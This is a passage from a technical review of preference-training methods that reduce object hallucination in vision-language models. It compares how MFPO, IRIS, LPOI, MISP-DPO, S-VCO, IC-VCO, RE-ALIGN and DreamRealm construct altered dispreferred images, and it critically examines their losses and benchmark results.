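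Jiang and colleagues also varied the weights of the three losses and the threshold of the margin loss. Equal weights gave 13.4% on Object HalBench. Multiplying a single weight by five gave 13.9% for the image reward loss, 14.5% for the margin loss, and 15.6% for the text loss. These differences are within the noise, though the heavier text loss was also the worst choice on MMHal-Bench. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 gave 15.7% and 16.0%. Changing the threshold should have little effect, because raising it from 0 to 0.4 increases the margin loss's gradient at the start of training by only a fifth. Jiang and colleagues did not try thresholds below zero.

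The exact balance of the losses thus seems to matter little. Other parts of the training matter more, as a comparison on the same text pairs shows. When Jiang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with mDPO on the RLHF-V corrections, 29.3% of its answers on Object HalBench contained an invented object, compared with 21.9% after MFPO's training without an image reward loss. Either mDPO's randomly cropped images did harm, or the two training procedures differ in some other way that matters more than the loss.

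## Corrupting only the key region

A random crop of the broccoli photograph may cut through the broccoli, or it may remove only a strip of tablecloth. If it removes only tablecloth, the caption is still true of the cropped picture. The image reward loss, which trains the model to assign a higher implicit reward with the original image, then penalizes the model for a correct description. Jiang and colleagues try to avoid such pairs by finding the part of the image that the chosen answer depends on and adding noise only there.

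### From the answer to its key words

Suppose the chosen caption is "A plate of food with broccoli and carrots" and the dispreferred one adds a fork. MFPO's search begins with the text alone. It builds a graph whose nodes are words and whose edges have weights, which are larger for words that are more closely connected. The first part of a weight comes from position:

$$p_{ij}=\sum_{a\in L_i}\sum_{b\in L_j}\frac{1}{1+|a-b|^{\varphi}}$$

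Here $L_i$ is the set of positions at which word $i$ occurs, and $\varphi$ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. With $\varphi=1$, "broccoli" and "carrots", which are two places apart, have a weight of $1/3\approx0.33$, while "plate" and "carrots", which are six places apart, have a weight of 0.14.

The second part comes from meaning. Each word has a vector $v_i$, and words with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures this similarity, and a constant $\gamma$ sets how much it counts:

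$$\mu_{ij}=p_{ij}+\gamma\,\frac{v_i\cdot v_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

Jiang and colleagues then use related words to turn $\mu_{ij}$ into a contextual weight $\tau_{ij}$, for which they give no formula. They multiply this weight by a factor that shrinks with the position $l_i$ of the word, so the final weight is $\omega_{ij}=\tau_{ij}\,e^{-\lambda l_i}$. They describe this factor as a way to emphasize proximity, but it depends on only one word's position, so it favours words near the beginning of the answer. That may still be reasonable, because descriptions tend to name their main subject early.

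A version of PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages, then scores the words. A page ranks highly on PageRank if other highly ranked pages link to it, and a word ranks highly here if it has heavy edges to other highly ranked words:

$$r_i\leftarrow(1-d)+d\sum_{j}\frac{\omega_{ij}}{\sum_k\omega_{jk}}\,r_j$$

Every word starts with the score $1-d$, where $d$ is a damping factor between 0 and 1. The algorithm repeats the update until the scores stop changing, then keeps the $K$ highest-scoring words.

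Suppose the broccoli caption has these made-up cosines: 0.7 between "broccoli" and "carrots", 0.6 between "food" and either vegetable, 0.4 between "plate" and "food", and 0.2 between "plate" and either vegetable. With $\gamma=1$, the usual $d=0.85$ and neither of the two adjustments, the scores converge to 1.15 for "food", 1.10 for "broccoli", 1.02 for "carrots" and 0.73 for "plate". If $K=2$, the key words are "food" and "broccoli".

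This ranking does not use the image. A word scores well if it is connected to the rest of the answer, which suits descriptions built around objects but suits other answers less well. If the question is how many carrots there are, the decisive word is "three", but a cluster of vegetable words may easily outrank it.

The fork isn't in the photograph, so it has no region to corrupt. The text pair trains the model to leave the fork out, while the image pair trains it to base the word "broccoli" on the broccoli in the image. The image pair can reduce invented forks only if the model generalizes and learns to check the image for each object before naming it.

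### From key words to noise

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), from Meta, outlines objects in images. Normally a user clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and SAM returns the pixels that belong to it. Jiang and colleagues use a modified version that maps each key word to a region $R$ of the image. They then mix the region with random noise $\epsilon$, drawn from a standard normal distribution:

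$$R'=\sqrt{a}\,R+\sqrt{1-a}\;\epsilon,\qquad a=\prod_{j=0}^{s}b_j$$

The formula comes from diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn noise back into pictures. Each of the $s$ steps keeps a fraction $b_j$ of the signal's variance, so the retained-signal factor $a$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $s$ grows. MFPO only adds noise, and it leaves the image outside the key region unchanged.

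If $a=0.25$, the region keeps $\sqrt{0.25}=0.5$ of its amplitude and gains noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.75}\approx0.87$. A bright pixel with a value of 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, becomes 0.4 plus this noise. About a third of the time it ends up below −0.47 or above 1.27, so a single noisy pixel is weak evidence of its original value.

A patch of pixels retains much more information about the
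 image than a single pixel does. The vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5 works on patches of 14 by 14 pixels. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, averaging over a patch largely cancels it, reducing its standard deviation to $0.87/14\approx0.06$, while the real differences in brightness between patches are only halved. Noise of this strength therefore destroys fine texture but can leave the broad shape and colour of the broccoli visible.

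Jiang and colleagues obtained their best results with 500 steps, but how much those steps corrupt the region depends on the schedule of the $b_j$. On one common schedule, in which the variance lost per step rises evenly from 0.01% to 2% over 1,000 steps, 500 steps leave $a\approx0.08$, so the region keeps 28% of its amplitude. A schedule that adds noise more slowly could leave most of the picture intact after the same number of steps.

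### Checking the regions by hand

Jiang and colleagues inspected 100 random examples and judged that 86% of the extracted keyphrases named important objects in the preference data. The other 14% were not the most critical words, but they found that adding noise to the corresponding regions still produced usable dispreferred images. They credit the result to short texts with simple relations between objects. With 100 examples, the true rate could plausibly be between the high seventies and the low nineties.

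In a second check, on 100 random images, SAM matched the key word to the correct region in over 90% of cases. It failed when a key word referred to something identifiable only from context. LISA, a segmentation model that can reason about a description, was correct in over 95% of cases. If errors in the two steps are independent, both steps are correct for roughly 77% of examples when SAM is used.

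When SAM finds no region, MFPO adds noise to the whole image. Jiang and colleagues call this suboptimal but say such images still improve the model. This fallback keeps every example in the training set, but in some pairs the altered image is noisy throughout.

Neither check tests whether the noise removes the evidence for the answer, which matters most for training. Even when a key word names an important object and SAM outlines it perfectly, the answer can depend on the object's position, which the noise may leave visible. Positions and numbers account for over a third of the human corrections in RLHF-V, the source of MFPO's text pairs. The noise may also leave the object recognizable, as the patch calculation suggests, and then the chosen answer is still true of the altered image.

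### How different the altered image should be

An altered image that differs too much from the original is of little use for training. A photograph of a bus, for example, matches the broccoli caption so poorly that the model can reject it without using the image's details, and the gradient of the image reward loss soon becomes very small.

The corrupted image can also be too similar to the original. If the alteration hardly affects the answer's probability, the two gradients in the image reward loss nearly cancel, and the training step barely changes the model. If it changes something irrelevant, the loss teaches the model to respond to irrelevant changes. A useful alteration leaves most of the scene unchanged but removes the evidence for the answer. Images altered this way are called hard negatives. Jiang and colleagues took the idea from work on text, where pairs of answers with moderate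 differences seem to train models best.

Both teams compared several kinds of alteration. The table gives the percentage of Object HalBench answers with an invented object and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench. The first row for each method comes from training without an image reward loss.

| Method and model | Dispreferred image | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO, Bunny-3B | none | 40.3 | 53 |
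| | a random other image | 40.7 | 46 |
| | crop of 20–50% | 33.7 | 42 |
| | MoCo v2 augmentation | 32.3 | 44 |
| | crop of 0–20% | 27.0 | 42 |
| MFPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 21.9 | 53 |
| | noise on the whole image | 21.7 | 56 |
| | noise on a random 20% | 16.5 | 52 |
| | noise on key regions | 13.4 | 49 |

The two halves come from different models and different text pairs, so only comparisons within a half are fair. In each half, the crudest alteration gave the same Object HalBench figure as training without any image reward loss. This would be expected if the model can easily tell the altered image from the original. But the random image did help on MMHal-Bench, where the hallucination rate fell by seven points and the score rose from 2.36 to 2.81 out of 6. So learning to reject an unrelated image seems to teach the model something, even if it does not stop the model from inventing objects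 in long descriptions.

MoCo v2 augmentation is a set of random transformations from research on visual representations, meant to vary a picture without changing what it shows. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may not make the image clearly worse. It represents the extreme of too much similarity to the original, and it did worse than their best crop but better than a random image.

Wang and colleagues' preferred crop is "cropping 0–20%", which could mean cutting away up to a fifth of the image or keeping at most a fifth. They write that the images "have parts erased", which fits the first reading, and that the images contain "insufficient visual information", which fits the second. If the percentage is the share removed, their result suggests that smaller alterations work better, but if it is the share kept, the more drastic alteration worked better. On either reading, a crop of the same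 picture worked better than an unrelated picture.

It is clearer what changed in MFPO's own comparison. Key-region noise beat whole-image noise by 8.3 points on Object HalBench, more than twice the standard error of the difference. Noise confined to some part of the image is therefore very likely better than noise everywhere, at least in this set-up. The fallback probably adds little, since a model trained entirely on whole-image noise did no better on Object HalBench than one trained with no altered images.

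The advantage of corrupting key regions rather than random ones is less certain. Random regions gave 16.5% and key regions 13.4%, a gap of 3.1 points, or about one standard error. Key regions also did better on the share of invented objects (6.6% against 8.5%) and on the MMHal-Bench score (2.69 against 2.45), so all three measures favor them. But the random regions covered 20% of each image, and Jiang and colleagues do not give the area of the key regions. If the areas differed, the amount of noise could explain some of the gap. A fairer test would add noise to regions of the same area that the answer does not mention.

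The evidence for the best noise level has a similar gap, because Jiang and colleagues found the optimum of 500 steps with noise on the whole image. They argue that less noise changes the picture too little, and that more erases critical details and makes the altered image too easy to recognize. The best level may well be higher for key regions, since erasing the broccoli completely while leaving the plate and table intact is close to what the method is meant to do.

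### Good results with noise on the whole image

Whole-image noise did much better in *IRIS* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026). *IRIS* uses the same image reward loss formula as MFPO and describes the dispreferred image as one that suppresses the evidence for the chosen answer. But it makes that image by adding noise to the entire picture, at step 500 of 1,000, without locating a key region.

The main novelty of IRIS is in the text pairs, which the model makes for itself. Li and colleagues first fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 on 5,700 examples from RLHF-V. The model then writes five answers for each image and question, and a score built from implicit rewards selects the best and the worst as a preference pair. Let $r_{\text{image}}$ be the average log-ratio per token between the current model and its predecessor when both have the image, and $r_{\text{text}}$ the same quantity without the image. The score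 is

$$S=r_{\text{image}}-0.7\,\max(0,\;r_{\text{text}}-r_{\text{image}})$$

The penalty lowers the scores of answers whose probability has risen more without the image than with it. For example, an answer with $r_{\text{image}}=0.20$ and $r_{\text{text}}=0.50$ scores $0.20-0.7\times0.30=-0.01$. An answer with $r_{\text{image}}=0.15$ and $r_{\text{text}}=0.05$ has no penalty and scores 0.15, so it ranks higher even though its reward with the image is lower. After each round of training, the improved model writes new answers for the next round.

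Two rounds reduced the share of Object HalBench answers with an invented object from 54.7% to 8.7% for the 7B model and from 49.3% to 10.0% for the 13B model. On AMBER, the 7B model's hallucination rate fell from 40.4% to 11.3%, while its coverage rose slightly from 50.1% to 51.1%. The improvement on MMHal-Bench was much smaller, from 59% to 50%. Li and colleagues emphasize that preference training used no external feedback, but the pipeline still relies on human work through the RLHF-V answers. Initial fine-tuning on those answers had already lowered the Object HalBench rate to 24.0%, and they also replace the model's own choice in some doubtful pairs.

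The image reward loss accounted for much of the improvement. Without it, the 7B model's hallucination rate was 25.4% instead of 11.3% on AMBER, and 19.3% instead of 8.7% on Object HalBench (another table in the paper gives 17.0% instead of 19.3% for the same setting). In MFPO, the same kind of noise had removed only 0.2 points.

Repeated rounds may explain part of the difference. At the start of a round, the reference model becomes a copy of the current one, so the implicit rewards return to zero and the image reward loss regains its full gradient. Li and colleagues tried four kinds of dispreferred image and measured the AMBER hallucination rate after each round:

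| Dispreferred image in IRIS | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| random other image | 20.4 | 21.6 |
| black image | 19.9 | 19.3 |
| random crop, enlarged to full size | 18.6 | 15.7 |
| noise on the whole image | 17.5 | 11.3 |

After one round, the choice of altered image made little difference. In the second, the black and random images brought no clear gain, while the crop and especially the noise continued to help. This supports the view that an altered image should keep some resemblance to the original, but it weakens the case for altering only key regions, because noise over the whole image can evidently be a good training signal. Such noise may have failed in MFPO more because of the noise schedule, the fixed text pairs or the single reference model than because it didn't target key regions. Nobody has yet run IRIS with noise on key regions only, which would be the natural way to find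 out.

### A series of masks

Adding noise to a region produces one altered image per example, whereas *LPOI* (Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim, 2025) produces a graded series of them. An object detector finds the objects in the image, and the method picks one to hide, looking first for objects mentioned in the opening sentence of the chosen answer, then in the question, then in the rest of the answer. It can also pick an object that the text does not mention. The method masks the object's bounding box and draws attention to the spot, for instance with a red circle.

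Even with the broccoli hidden, the image may still support the caption, because a model may infer the broccoli from its surroundings. The method therefore tests the masked image on a separate vision-language model, Idefics2-8B, and tries another object if that model doesn't hallucinate. MFPO doesn't include this check.

With a list of five images, the masks cover 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the box, starting from the side nearest the edge of the picture. Training asks the model to rank the five by how much of the object they show. Write $S_k$ for the implicit reward of the chosen answer with image $k$, where image 1 is the original and image $L$ has the object fully masked. The listwise loss is

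$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}}=-\log\prod_{k=1}^{L}\frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{L}e^{S_j}}$$

Each factor is the probability of picking image $k$ from those not yet ranked, as in the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to lists. For $L=2$, the loss equals the image reward loss. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues replace the image reward loss with this list loss and keep the text and margin losses.

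They trained three models on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback and reran DPO and mDPO on the same data. The figures are percentages of Object HalBench answers with an invented object:

| Model | Base | DPO | mDPO | LPOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.7 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 24.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44.3 | 38.3 | 33.3 | 24.3 |
| Idefics2-8B | 6.3 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 5.3 |

LPOI improved on mDPO by 6.4 and 9.0 points for the two LLaVA models. On MMHal-Bench, both methods had the same hallucination rates, 59% for the 7B model and 57% for the 13B model. With the 7B model, coverage on AMBER was nearly the same, at 51.9% for LPOI and 52.5% for mDPO, so LPOI's gains do not seem to come from describing much less of each image. Crowd workers who compared answers on 80 image-question pairs also preferred those of an Idefics2-8B model trained with LPOI.

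LPOI differs from mDPO both in hiding a chosen object and in ranking a series of images, and its tests do not separate the effects of these two changes. They omit the obvious comparison, a list of only two images with the same masks. With Idefics2-8B, lists of three, four and five images gave 7.3%, 6.7% and 5.3%. Longer lists did better, but the difference between three and five images is about six answers on 300 instances, and the two shorter lists did no better than the untrained model's 6.3%. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate was 36% for all three list lengths.

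A longer list also gives the images more weight in training. When all five rewards are zero, the gradient raises the original image's reward with a strength of 0.8 and lowers the fully masked image's with a strength of 1.28, compared with 0.5 each for a single pair. The added weight alone is probably not the explanation, though, since multiplying the image reward loss by five did not improve MFPO.

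Most of the other tests also used Idefics2-8B, whose hallucination rate was already so low that improvements are hard to detect. It hallucinates little partly because it says little, with coverage of only 36.5% on AMBER. Omitting the check by a second model did not meaningfully change its hallucination rate, which went from 5.3% to 6.0% on Object HalBench and from 36% to 35% on MMHal-Bench. The check took over five hours for 10,000 examples, while detecting the objects took 21 minutes. Highlighting the mask appeared to have a larger effect on MMHal-Bench, where the hallucination rate was 35% with highlighting and 40% without, a difference of about five questions.

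Training with the listwise loss takes longer because every example includes five images. One pass through 5,000 examples took 6.2 hours with LPOI, 4.0 with mDPO and 2.2 with DPO. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues therefore also trained each method for 20 hours on the same graphics processor. LPOI still had the lowest MMHal-Bench hallucination rate, at 38%, followed by mDPO at 42% and DPO at 51%, although DPO made three times as many passes through the data as LPOI.

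The ranking also makes detecting damage a less effective shortcut. Four of LPOI's five images have a mask, so detecting a mask is not enough to rank those four. The model could still rank them by mask size, without knowing what the masks cover.

### Several photographs at once

The third variant uses other photographs as the dispreferred images instead of altering the original. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single altered image teaches the model about only one kind of error. If the only contrast to a red apple is a green one, the model may learn to reject a green apple but not a pear or the wrong kitchen. The paper's method, MISP-DPO, uses three COCO photographs for each example, chosen to differ from the original in different ways.

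To choose the photographs, the method uses CLIP's image and text encoders to represent each image, together with the question, as a vector. It subtracts each candidate's vector from the original's to get a difference vector. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active units, then breaks each difference into factors that may correspond to things such as object, colour or layout. A candidate scores higher if its difference is hard to rebuild and if that difference activates the units strongly. The method picks the photographs one at a time, giving a bonus to candidates that are unlike those already picked.

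The loss then asks the original image to beat all the others, without ranking them among themselves. With $S_0$ for the chosen answer's implicit reward with the original image and $S_1,\dots,S_N$ for its rewards with the others,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}}=-\log\frac{e^{S_0}}{e^{S_0}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{S_i}}$$

The gradient pushes down the reward $S_i$ of each dispreferred image in proportion to $e^{S_i}$. If three of these images have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, they receive 67%, 24% and 9% of the total push, so training concentrates on the image that the model scores as most compatible with the answer.

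Ideally the sum would run over a very large pool of photographs, but that would take too much computation. Importance sampling estimates such a sum from a few draws by dividing each drawn item's contribution by its probability of being drawn. A photograph that is twice as likely to be drawn then counts half as much, so the preference for informative photographs does not bias the estimate. However, this correction assumes random draws with known probabilities, and MISP-DPO always selects the highest-scoring candidate. Li and colleagues do not explain how to reconcile the two in their description of the method.

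They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the RLHF-V pairs and report an average improvement of 30.1% over the base model across five benchmarks. DPO achieved 21.1%, and a version of their method with three random photographs achieved 22.2%. Careful selection of the images therefore seems to matter far more than their number. The average is a loose measure, though, because it combines nine relative changes, and one HallusionBench score that rose from 12.3 to 24.8 accounts for over a third of their total.

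On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate was 51.0% for the base model, 37.5% after DPO, 36.5% with random photographs and 32.3% with selected ones. The last two rates differ by four questions out of 96. mDPO did worse than plain DPO, at 49.8%. Both Wang and colleagues and Pesaran zadeh and colleagues found that mDPO did better than DPO when they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs from VLFeedback, so the ranking of the two methods seems to depend on the data or other training details. On the object-recognition benchmark POPE, MISP-DPO scored 83.9 and the base model 84.4.

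Photographs from COCO contain no noise or masks that a model could recognize them by. But they show completely different scenes, so the model can often reject them without checking the one detail the answer depends on.

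## Editing the key region into a realistic contradiction

A dispreferred image can be an undamaged image of the same scene with only the key region changed. For example, an image editor could replace the carrots in the photograph of broccoli and carrots with potatoes and leave the plate, table and lighting alone. The edited image would look like an ordinary photograph, but the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and carrots" would be false, so a model would have to look at the vegetables to prefer the original.

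### The shortcut objection

The argument for edited images starts from the objection that *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* raises to damaged ones: a model can take the shortcut of rejecting them as unrealistic, without checking the details in the answer. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, extend the objection to undamaged pictures. They describe an image as a function of three factors:

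$$m=f(c,\,C,\,U)$$

Here $c$ is the detail at issue, $C$ is the rest of the scene, and $U$ includes style and lighting. An image generator that draws the contradictory picture from a caption can't preserve details the caption omits, so it changes $C$ and $U$ along with $c$. Neural networks tend to learn the simplest cue that separates their training examples, and a difference in style is a simpler cue than a missing carrot. A good edit therefore changes $c$ and keeps $C$ and $U$ almost the same.

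The evidence that models learn this shortcut is mixed. MFPO got poor results with noise over the whole image. The shortcut could explain this, but so could the simpler possibility that easy pairs soon stop producing a useful gradient. The same kind of noise worked well in IRIS, which is evidence against the shortcut.

*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* also gives evidence against a strong form of the objection. It compares five kinds of altered image: black images, crops with half the original width and height, images with Gaussian noise, images generated from captions, and similar photographs from the same data set. Noisy, generated and similar images worked better than black images and crops, both with mDPO and with the paper's own method, SymMPO. If models mainly learned to detect damage, noisy images should have been among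 the worst.

A more direct test would take a model trained on noisy images and show it two new pictures, one with noise over a patch of tablecloth and the food intact, and one with the carrots cleanly edited into potatoes. A model that had learned the shortcut would lower the caption's probability for the noisy tablecloth but not for the potatoes. If the model instead lowered it only for the potatoes, that would refute the objection, at least for that kind of training. The two papers that raise the objection do not report such a test.

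### A data set of minimal contrasts

*Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* introduces a training method, S-VCO, and a data set, Minimal Visual Contrasts (MVC). The researchers selected the data set's image pairs from two existing collections, CounterCurate and FineCops-Ref, which together hold about 128,000 pairs. The two images in a pair differ in an object, an attribute such as colour or size, the number of objects, or the objects' positions. Image generators and editors made most of the altered images, but the left–right reversals are just mirror images of the photographs.

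Because the generated images vary in quality, the researchers applied two filters. Both turn the two images of a pair into vectors and measure the cosine similarity between them:

- SigLIP is a vision encoder that learned by matching images with texts, so its vectors mostly capture what a picture is about. The filter keeps a pair only if the similarity is above 0.7. This removes pairs whose overall content differs too much, for instance because the generator turned a kitchen into a garden.
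- DINOv2 learned from images alone, and its vectors capture more visual detail. The filter keeps a pair only if the similarity is below 0.5. This removes pairs that look almost the same, including those in which the generator failed to make the intended change.

The images in each remaining pair have different DINOv2 embeddings but similar SigLIP embeddings. They should be hard for vision-language models to distinguish, because these models often use SigLIP or an encoder like it.

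However, the DINOv2 filter is poorly suited to selecting minimal contrasts. If an editor replaces one small carrot and leaves everything else alone, the two pictures' DINOv2 features may remain very similar, in which case the filter discards a perfect edit. A pair in which the generator also changed the background or style is more likely to pass. The filter can detect that the picture changed, but not whether the change was limited to the intended detail.

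The researchers kept about 12% of the object and attribute pairs and 9% of the count pairs for MVC. The finished set has 11,149 pairs, of which 7,189 change an object or an attribute, 919 change a count and 3,041 change positions. The researchers sampled the left–right reversals at random instead of filtering them. Mirroring a photograph leaves no traces of editing, but it moves everything in the scene and reverses any writing.

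The original captions are short, so GPT-4o turned them into questions and answers. It first wrote a question that would naturally bring out the difference between the two captions, without mentioning that there were two. It then reworded the question and both captions without adding or removing details. In one example, one caption describes a blonde woman sweeping the floor, and the other describes her as black-haired. The question is about her hair colour and clothes, and the two answers differ only in hair colour.

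To test this preparation, the researchers trained LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B on the same number of random pairs without filtering or rewriting. The model improved by an average of 6.8% over its base across the benchmarks, compared with 8.6% after training on MVC. Because the test removed filtering and rewriting together, it cannot separate their effects. For every method, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, which makes a gap of this size less certain.

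MVC includes a correct answer for each image, so S-VCO can use every pair in both directions. This matters because edited images may have their own telltale traces, and a model could learn to reject those. Suppose it lowers the log-ratio of any answer by 10 whenever it detects an edited image. With $\beta=0.1$, the image reward loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313 on the pair that favours the original. On the reverse pair, which favours the edited image for its own answer, the loss rises from 0.693 to 1.313. The total rises from 1.386 to 1.626, so training discourages the shortcut. (S-VCO's loss also compares each image with no image, but the argument is the same.)

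When the researchers used the pairs in one direction only, the average improvement fell from 8.6% to 6.0%. This drop is consistent with the reverse pairs blocking a shortcut, but those pairs also give the model twice as many correct answers to learn from, which could help on its own.

### From a hallucination to an edited image

Deng and colleagues made new edits for their method, IC-VCO. They started with about 21,400 examples from the SymMPO data set, each with an image, a question, a chosen answer and a dispreferred one. Their pipeline has four steps:

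1. QwenVL-Plus, a vision-language model from Alibaba, plans the edit. If the dispreferred answer contains a specific hallucination, the plan is to make it true. If not, the plan is to contradict a detail in the chosen answer. The instruction must avoid changes to the scene's structure, background or style.
2. The same model rewrites the chosen answer to fit the planned image and changes as few words as possible. "Broccoli and carrots" might become "broccoli and potatoes". The two answers then have the same style and nearly the same length, and the pipeline records which tokens differ.
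3. An image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, carries out the instruction. It works on a square canvas, so the pipeline adds white margins to the photograph instead of stretching it, then removes them afterwards. This keeps the unedited parts of the two images aligned.
4. QwenVL-Plus checks the result. It discards failed edits and images with unintended changes, and corrects small errors in the rewritten answer.

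Editing took about 14 seconds per image on one graphics processor, or roughly 83 hours for the whole set. The pipeline produced 19,453 pairs, a success rate of 91%:

| What the edit does | Attribute edits | Existence edits | Relation edits | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a hallucination true | 7,560 | 7,463 | 715 | 15,738 |
| Contradicts a true detail | 3,072 | 530 | 113 | 3,715 |
| Either | 10,632 | 7,993 | 828 | 19,453 |

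Only 4% of the edits change a relation between objects, whereas a fifth of the human corrections in RLHF-V concern positions alone. Deng and colleagues suggest that this shortage may partly explain their method's mixed results on relations.

Four fifths of the edits make a hallucination true, but this does not always make the chosen answer false. Suppose the dispreferred caption mentions a fork that is not in the photograph. If the editor adds a fork, that caption becomes true, but the chosen answer, "A plate of food with broccoli and carrots", is still true. The image reward loss would then penalize a correct description, as it does when a random crop removes only tablecloth. The planning step should exclude such cases, since it searches for hallucinations that contradict the chosen answer. But the final check covers only the edit and the new answer. It does not cover whether the chosen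 answer has become false.

The edits preserve most of the scene. Deng and colleagues used CLIP to compare each altered image with its original, on a scale where identical images score 100. The edited images averaged 94.72, while images generated from text averaged 72.88. An editor that changed nothing would score 100, so the high average supports the claim that the background stayed the same but does not show that the intended detail changed.

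The edited pairs were also harder to learn. During IC-VCO training, the chosen answer had the higher implicit reward less often on edited pairs than on pairs with generated images. Deng and colleagues conclude that the edited pairs require finer visual discrimination. This is probably part of the explanation, and every method they tested scored somewhat higher overall with edited pairs. But wrong labels and answers that are still true after the edit would also make pairs harder to learn. The wording matters too, because the two answers that IC-VCO compares differ by only a few words in the edited set.

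### Similar photographs in place of edits

*RE-ALIGN* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids traces of editing by using another real photograph from the training set as the dispreferred image. It starts from 11,000 images, each with a chosen answer. GPT-4o mini blanked out words for objects, attributes and relations in each answer, and CLIP found the ten photographs most similar to each original. The model being trained then filled in the blanks using the closest photograph instead of the original.

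If the completed text was too similar to the chosen answer (a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more between their sentence vectors), the method used the next photograph instead. The first text below that threshold became the dispreferred answer in a text pair, and the photograph used to complete it became the dispreferred image in an image pair.

These photographs are close to the originals in content. Xing and colleagues measured the CLIP similarity between a detailed caption of the original and different images. It averaged 0.278 for the original, 0.238 for the retrieved photograph and 0.069 for a random one. By this measure, the retrieved photograph is about four fifths of the way from a random image to the original, so a model cannot easily reject it by topic.

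A retrieved photograph might sometimes be too close to the original. In one of the paper's examples, the chosen answer says a man and his dog are on a beach, jogging or walking along the shore. The text the model completed from another photograph says they are on a beach, walking or standing. If the second photograph really shows this, most of the chosen answer is true of it. Retrieval also gives no control over which details change. In other cases, the two photographs may differ in dozens of details at once, and the model can use whichever is easiest to detect.

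The retrieved images added little on POPE, the object-recognition benchmark. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding the image reward loss to plain DPO changed accuracy by +0.47, +0.13 and −0.07 points in the benchmark's three settings. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, rose by 1.8 points. Xing and colleagues also tried weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for the image reward loss and report the same scores for all three on all five tests. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce identical scores, so the table may contain an error.

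### How reliable the editor and the judge are

IC-VCO's 91% success rate depends on the judgement of QwenVL-Plus, which also planned the edits. If that model miscounts the carrots in an image when it writes the instruction, it may miscount them again when it checks the result. It also has information about the intended edit, which could bias it towards reporting that the change was made. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline may introduce verification errors and editing artifacts, and they report no human check of the pairs.

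The later *DreamRealm* (Cui, Chai and colleagues, 2026) did include human review. It collected wrong answers that Qwen3.5-9B gave or rated as likely, and edited the photographs to make those answers true. GPT-Image-2 made the edits, and Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and scored them. For many questions, the judging model also answered from the edited image without seeing the intended answer. Twelve professional annotators then decided whether the image supported the new answer.

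| Stage | Number | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates for editing | 96,320 | 100% |
| The editor produced an image | 91,986 | 95.5% |
| The judging model approved it | 43,169 | 44.8% |
| A person approved it | 28,960 | 30.1% |

People approved only two thirds of the DreamRealm images that had passed the automatic checks. The error rate for IC-VCO's pairs may be different, because the two projects used different editors and judges, and nearly three fifths of DreamRealm's candidates involved counting, which is difficult for editors and judges alike. Only 26% of the counting candidates survived all the stages, compared with 42% for colour and 56% for the existence of an object. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a model's approval as proof that an edit worked.

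The human review also has limits. The annotators reviewed 500 images an hour, about seven seconds each, and most images had only one reviewer. They rejected 10,200 of the 24,752 counting images that reached them, but only one image in each of the identification, action, scene description and miscellaneous categories. A difference this large suggests that the review did not work the same way for every category.

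Projects also define a successful edit differently. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reports that 4,396 of 5,079 edits (86.6%) succeeded. It instructs the planning model to change one object or one attribute and to reject any edit that would leave two plausible answers. These rules are sensible, but including them in a prompt does not guarantee that the finished image follows them.

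It is harder to verify that an edit changes only one thing than to verify that the new answer is true. DreamRealm's annotators judged only the answer. Cui and colleagues had the judging model score how minimal each edit was and required at least four out of five, but they note that this does not guarantee the smallest possible edit. If local editing fails, their pipeline can redraw the whole picture, which must then pass the same test.

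Some additional changes are unavoidable. In one of DreamRealm's examples, the editor enlarges a small red cube so that "large" becomes the correct answer. The bigger cube also needs a bigger shadow and hides more of the background. Without these changes, the picture would look unrealistic, and the model could again reject it for that reason.

Invisible changes may matter more for the shortcut objection. Many editors regenerate the whole image, which can leave faint traces even in areas that look untouched. The original photograph lacks these traces, so a model could learn to tell the two images apart without looking at the carrots. One remedy would be to pass the original through the same editor with an instruction to change nothing. Both images would then have similar traces, and only the intended edit would reliably distinguish them.

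## Altered images that elicit dispreferred answers

The dispreferred answer in a text pair can also come from asking the model the usual question about an altered image. In the simplest version, ordinary DPO then compares that answer with the preferred one, given the original image and the question, so the altered image does not appear in the loss.

Suppose a photograph $m$ shows broccoli and carrots, and $m'$ is a copy with the carrots blurred. Shown $m'$, the model writes "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork". Call this answer $y'$ and the correct caption $y_w$. The image reward loss and DPO widen different gaps:

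$$\underbrace{\hat r(m,y_w)-\hat r(m',y_w)}_{\text{one answer, two images}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\hat r(m,y_w)-\hat r(m,y')}_{\text{two answers, one image}}$$

Either gap can widen without the other. Suppose training raises the log-ratios of both the correct caption and the fork caption by 2 with the original image, and lowers the correct caption's log-ratio by 3 with the blurred copy. With $\beta=0.1$, the image reward loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474, but the DPO loss stays at 0.693. The model has become more sensitive to the blur, but also more likely to describe a fork that isn't in the image.

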